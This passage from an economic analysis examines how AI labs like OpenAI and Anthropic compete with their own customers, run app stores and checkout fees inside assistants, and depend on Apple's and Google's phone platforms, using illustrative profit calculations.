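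Anthropic also depends on some of these competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and that all three resell its models. Apple entered app markets on its own phones, whereas Anthropic has to sell to companies that already use Microsoft's software every day, and it runs its models partly on computers rented from Microsoft.

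This objection matters less for small application companies, which lose the market whether Microsoft or Anthropic wins it. But it weakens the claim that a model maker can take whatever market it wants.

A lab that pulled far ahead would avoid both low prices and established competitors. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly implausible and expect the upgrades that now absorb the labs' revenue to slow. Anthropic is planning for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, and reports the company's view that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

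### Keeping the best models off the market

A lab with a lead could stop selling its best model and use it only in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this would make most sense for a lab with a narrow lead, because rivals will soon push down the price of access and the lab may earn more by using its lead to establish products first. A lab with a long lead could sell access at a high price, and a lab with no lead would gain nothing by withholding its model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Narayanan and Kapur discuss, expects a milder version in which the leading labs let their API businesses decline.

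In the example, selling tokens earns the model maker $40 in each market, and replacing the outside app earns $202.50. A model maker that stopped selling tokens altogether would have to take over about one market in five to break even. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out the cost of developing the products and competition from apps that use other labs' models. No lab could build products for even a fifth of the ways its customers use its models. It would do better to keep selling in most fields and withhold the model only where it had its own product.

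Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Losing API revenue would also alarm investors. But OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor its new models shows that a lab can withhold a model from one company while selling it to everyone else. Customers already worry about access for other reasons. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the labs' pledges to slow AI development had unsettled some startups.

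The effect on downstream firms would depend on how much better the withheld model is than the best one still on sale. Suppose it makes a product worth $3 more to each customer. An outside company with similar costs could then compete only if its data, integration and reputation gave it an advantage worth more than $3 to the customer. Even a small advantage was enough when the company could buy the same model the lab used. Companies doing routine work would hardly notice, because cheaper models already do it well. Companies selling the most difficult coding or legal work would suffer most, and they also pay the labs the highest prices.

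### A wider threat with less force behind it

When AI labs enter their customers' markets, they threaten more kinds of company than smartphone platforms did. Apple mostly added utilities, while the labs have moved into software development, law and finance within about two years. A company that mainly contributes good instructions for someone else's model has less protection than most app developers had, because the next model may work well without those instructions.

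A lab that enters its customers' market has fewer ways to favour its own product than Apple had. Apple could install its app on every iPhone, charge rivals a commission and deny them access to some of the phone's features. A lab can withhold its model from rivals, but they can buy another lab's model and sell to the same customers. A specialist company with private data or a trusted name may therefore face less danger from a lab than Spotify did from Apple.

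Nobody has yet measured the effect of the labs' entry into their customers' markets, as Leyden did for Apple. Such a study would need the profits of companies like Cursor, Harvey and Spellbook after paying for models, which are private. It would also need a comparison group. Leyden used Android apps, but when Anthropic enters the legal market, every legal software company faces the new product, including those that use OpenAI's models. Markets the labs have not entered might serve instead, but the labs choose the most promising markets first, and sales in those might have grown faster anyway.

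## AI assistants as app stores

Cursor and Spellbook found their own customers and bought access to models to serve them. A shoe shop that appears in ChatGPT wants to reach OpenAI's users and may have no use for its models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

An assistant that people use to deal with outside companies can meet both of Hagiu and Wright's tests for a platform. Its owner controls access to customers rather than an input, so it could charge a commission on sales, as Apple does, or sell prominent placement, as Google does in search. Either would give it a share in a seller's success, which a price per token barely does. ChatGPT has long brought in more revenue than OpenAI's API, as Narayanan and Kapur point out, but that revenue has come mainly from subscribers rather than sellers.

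### The GPT Store

OpenAI first opened a store in January 2024. It offered GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had made more than 3 million of them in two months. OpenAI promised to start a revenue programme in the first quarter that would pay American builders based on how much people used their GPTs.

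Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI later tested such payments with small groups of American builders. By December 2025, VentureBeat had seen few updates about the store and heard little from builders about earning large sums.

OpenAI's store probably suffered because its payment scheme differed from Apple's. iPhone owners paid for apps, and Apple kept part of the money. GPT users paid OpenAI for a subscription, so anything OpenAI gave to builders came out of its own revenue. If OpenAI had set aside $10 million a year and divided it equally among 3 million GPTs, each would have earned $3.33 a year. Most GPTs also added little value, because a rival could write similar instructions in an afternoon.

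### Apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI tried again in October 2025 with outside companies' apps that run inside a conversation and can show maps, buttons and sliders. It opened submissions to all developers in December. Users could call an app by name or pick it from a menu, and OpenAI was experimenting with suggesting apps itself.

OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) allowed apps to sell physical goods by linking to an outside checkout, but not to sell digital goods or subscriptions. On a help page in June 2026, OpenAI still promised details on how developers could make money "in the future". Apple, by contrast, had set its commission before its store opened.

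CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI set out in September 2026 to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI, with software from Adobe and others inside it. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes a directory of full apps and automatic app recommendations during conversations. Large business customers can also spend part of the money they have committed to OpenAI on approved software from its partners. Anthropic had opened a similar marketplace in March. The total that developers have earned from ChatGPT apps is not public.

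OpenAI also began letting people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in about 15 other companies' apps. In the earlier example, a developer who pays $2 per copy for tokens charges $6 and earns $160. If customers' subscriptions covered the tokens, the developer would charge $5 and earn $250. A rival model maker would struggle to match that by cutting its token price, so this gives developers a reason to stay with OpenAI even though models are easy to swap.

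### The 4 percent fee

OpenAI came closest to charging a commission like Apple's with Instant Checkout, which it launched in September 2025. Shoppers could buy from American Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and OpenAI expected more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. The merchant handled payment, delivery and returns, and paid OpenAI "a small fee" (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025).

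From late January 2026, OpenAI's fee for Shopify merchants was 4 percent of each sale through ChatGPT checkout (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*), on top of ordinary transaction charges. Merchants had to opt in, but those who didn't would still appear in ChatGPT's answers with links to their own websites (InternetRetailing, 2026, *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information*).

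Four percent is low beside Apple's 30, but Apple charges nothing on physical goods. Whether a merchant should pay depends on how many of the assistant's sales are new, meaning that the customer would not otherwise have bought from that merchant. Let m be the merchant's profit on a sale before the fee, f the fee and n the share of sales that are new. Without the assistant, the merchant would still make the other sales and pay no fee on them. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if

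m − f > (1 − n)m, or n > f/m.

The profits in this table are illustrations.

| Seller | Profit on a $100 sale before the fee | Fee | Share of sales that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | $5 | $4 | 80% |
| Clothes shop | $20 | $4 | 20% |
| Game company | $90 | $30 | 33% |

A supermarket would need four in five sales to be new for a 4 percent fee to pay off, while a game company could pay 30 percent if a third of its sales were new. Sellers of digital goods are therefore much better able to pay a commission, but OpenAI did not let apps sell those goods. The free links made matters worse for OpenAI, because shoppers who couldn't buy in the chat could click through to the merchant's website.

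OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that between a dozen and about 30 Shopify merchants had been using it. Fortune (2026) says that the fee deterred merchants from adopting it and that it was prone to errors. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says instead that Instant Checkout was not flexible enough, and that merchants will handle checkout themselves.

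Lost sales were probably a bigger problem than the fee. Walmart found that shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Suppose a retailer makes $20 of profit on each $100 sale, and three in a hundred shoppers buy on its website but only one in a hundred buys in the chat. For every hundred shoppers, the retailer earns $60 on the website and $20 in the chat, before a 4 percent fee. The lost sales cost it $40, while the fee costs it $4.

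Google still offers checkout in its own assistant, Gemini. Gap agreed in March to sell inside Gemini through Google's commerce protocol, while Walmart and Sephora put their own apps or assistants inside chatbots and kept more control.

OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called dots, buy things for American subscribers on the Pro plan. The user approves each purchase, and the card network issues a substitute card number that the shop can accept with its existing systems. OpenAI takes no share of the purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

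Instant Checkout needed each merchant's agreement, whereas Wallet works unless a merchant blocks it, so Wallet should cover many more merchants. But a merchant that has signed nothing with OpenAI is harder to charge, so a fee might have to come from the card companies or the user.

### Selling the recommendation

An assistant can also earn money by favouring one seller over another. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that products offering it would not rank higher in the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT's ranking of those merchants took into account whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A shop that didn't pay the fee could therefore lose a sale to another shop selling the same product.

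The value of being chosen depends on how many other options the shopper sees. If a seller makes m on a sale, and the chance of selling is p₁ when the assistant favours it and p₀ otherwise, the seller will pay up to

m(p₁ − p₀)

for each shopper. Suppose a shoe shop makes $20 a pair. If the assistant shows a list, first place might raise the chance of a sale from 30 to 50 percent and be worth $4. If an agent buys from a single shop without showing the list, the chance rises from zero to 100 percent and the choice is worth $20. Several similar shops bidding for it could hand nearly all their profit to the agent's owner.

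Few people shop this way yet. Regular users of assistants told Forrester in March 2026 that completing purchases was their least common use of them. ChatGPT Wallet still asks the user to check the items, total and card before each payment, but OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending or types of goods.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 with American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. This policy protects users' trust but prevents OpenAI from selling ChatGPT's choice of what to recommend, which is the most valuable thing in the example. Google has sold ads around its AI-generated search answers since 2024. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

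### What keeps people with one assistant

A seller has to accept an assistant's terms only if it can't reach the same customer another way. Most people carry only one phone, but many use more than one assistant. In a survey of 2,111 American adults in March 2026, PYMNTS's *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone* found that active users had more than two AI services on average, and the heaviest users had nearly four. Most had a favourite, though, and a shopper who asks only that assistant about shoes will see only the shops it suggests.

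Placement on the phone seems to influence which assistants people use. In the survey, 73 percent of Android users used Gemini, which comes with the phone, compared with 49 percent of iPhone users. Some of the difference may arise because people who already liked Google's products chose Android. ChatGPT was still more popular than Gemini among Android users, at 78 percent, so being the default can bring an assistant many users without keeping a rival out.

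Office software shows a similar limit. The research firm Recon Analytics, cited by PYMNTS, found that only 18 percent of employees with access to both Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT chose Copilot. Among employees whose employer provided only Copilot, 68 percent used it.

Stored personal information may do more to keep users from switching assistants. Shipper tested a dot that read his email and messages. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't seen. If he switched, a new assistant could read the same inbox with his permission, but it would lack what the old one had learned from months of corrections and conversations. Shipper found the dot too unreliable to recommend at launch, but it had already become his main way of using ChatGPT.

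The Model Context Protocol makes it easier for developers to serve several assistants. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools, and OpenAI and Google also support it. A company that builds a connection for ChatGPT can reuse much of it for Claude or Gemini, but it still has to win users and a place in the directory and recommendations of each assistant.

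Even if developers can easily connect their apps to AI assistants, the assistants' owners could still charge high fees, because each assistant may control access to its own users, as the platforms do in Jeon and Rey's model. Open standards therefore help developers most when users also move freely between assistants.

### Companies that refuse

Constantin reports that Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its site, that Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking agents, and that United Airlines said in November 2026 it would block them from booking tickets. Customers come to these companies directly, and the companies could lose them if an agent compared sellers. Amazon keeps outside agents from buying even though it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February.

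Amazon has also built its own agent. Its Buy for Me feature completes purchases on other companies' websites, and its wider shopping programme covers 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, according to PYMNTS. If every large seller blocks rival agents and deploys its own, no assistant can offer every seller's products.

Small sellers have less to gain by refusing. An unknown shop gets few direct visitors, so most of the sales an assistant brings it are new. Under the formula above, it can therefore afford a much higher fee. Large companies could keep their independence while small ones paid for access, much as Netflix could avoid Apple's commission but a new game could not.

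### The phone in front of the assistant

Most people reach assistants at least partly through a phone, where OpenAI is itself a downstream firm. Apple usually takes $6 a month in the first year of a $20 monthly subscription bought in an iPhone app. If serving the subscriber costs OpenAI $8 a month, Apple's commission takes half of the $12 OpenAI would otherwise have made. In the United States, OpenAI can avoid the commission by linking to its own website, and for now Apple charges no fee for this.

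Customers spent $1.35 billion in ChatGPT's iPhone and Android apps from January to July 2025, according to an Appfigures estimate that TechCrunch published that August. At a 30 percent commission, Apple and Google together would have received at most $405 million of it. PYMNTS gives the same $1.35 billion as Apple's revenue from the ChatGPT app in 2025, but this is almost certainly customer spending rather than Apple's share.

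Apple also has rules for a store within an app. It allows chatbots, plug-ins and small web-based apps inside a larger one, but holds the larger app's owner responsible for everything offered. The smaller programs need Apple's permission to use the phone's own functions, and must generally use Apple's payment system to sell digital goods. In November 2025 Apple introduced a 15 percent commission on qualifying sales within these programs.

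These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to charge its own commission on top of Apple's. If Apple took 30 percent of a $10 digital item and OpenAI took 30 percent of the remaining $7, the developer would keep $4.90. Apple doesn't charge commission on physical goods, which may be one reason OpenAI started with them.

Agents that write software create a further conflict, because they could make programs on request that people now get from the App Store. Apple doesn't let apps download code that changes what they do. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had held up updates to Replit and Vibecode, two apps that let users build software with AI. Apple's rules also require an app to get the user's permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI.

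### What Apple pays for a model

Apple's agreement with Google provides a rare estimate of what a phone maker pays for a leading AI model. In January 2026 they announced that Apple would base its next models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Google's Gemini. They did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google was paying Apple about 20 times as much to be the default search engine.

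A gap this large suggests that access to iPhone owners is worth far more than a model that other labs could replace, although the two payments buy different things and the reported figure may not cover the whole agreement. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year for a similar arrangement. Apple could turn that down because it could use Google's model instead. Since people talk to Siri, Google supplies the model without gaining a direct relationship with Apple's users, much as Intel supplied processors for Windows computers.

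When Apple let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT in 2024, neither company paid the other, according to Bloomberg. Apple considered exposure to its users enough compensation for OpenAI.

### Free models for developers

Apple also gives app developers a small model that runs on the phone. It works offline with no charge per token, and developers can add it with as few as three lines of code, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Model for AI Explained*. The journaling app Stoic uses it to write personal prompts without sending the user's entries to a server.

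Free models reduce model makers' income and can increase Apple's. The next table uses the same app as before, with a 30 percent commission, and compares paying $2 for tokens per copy with using a free model that does the job equally well.

| | Tokens at $2 per copy | Free model on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the app | $6.43 | $5.00 |
| Model maker receives | $71 | $0 |
| Apple receives | $69 | $75 |
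| Developer keeps | $89 | $175 |

Almost all the model maker's income goes instead to the developer as higher profit and to users as a lower price, and Apple's commission rises by $6. This applies only to tasks a small model can handle. A contract review would still need a larger one. The free model also works only on recent Apple devices, so a developer who relies on it has to build something else for Android.

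### Who can charge for access

Apple and Google are better placed to charge for access than OpenAI. OpenAI has more than a billion users, but few merchants agreed to its 4 percent fee, it takes no cut of Wallet purchases, and it still pays Apple and Google commission on many of its subscriptions. Apple earns money from other companies' assistants without having a leading assistant of its own.

Google is in a stronger position than Apple if people start to let agents shop for them. Apple's commission doesn't cover physical goods, but Google already sells advertisements to the companies that sell them, and it owns both a phone operating system and a leading assistant, Gemini. In 2025 Judge Mehta limited how Google can use the two together by barring it from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, so phone makers are still free to offer a rival assistant.

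OpenAI may try to avoid Apple's commission on some purchases by making a phone of its own. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in April 2026 that it was developing one with Qualcomm, MediaTek and Luxshare, with mass production planned for 2028 and an agent in place of the usual screen of apps. PYMNTS expects such a phone to need Android, because few people would buy one without their existing apps. OpenAI might then still depend on Google's app store.
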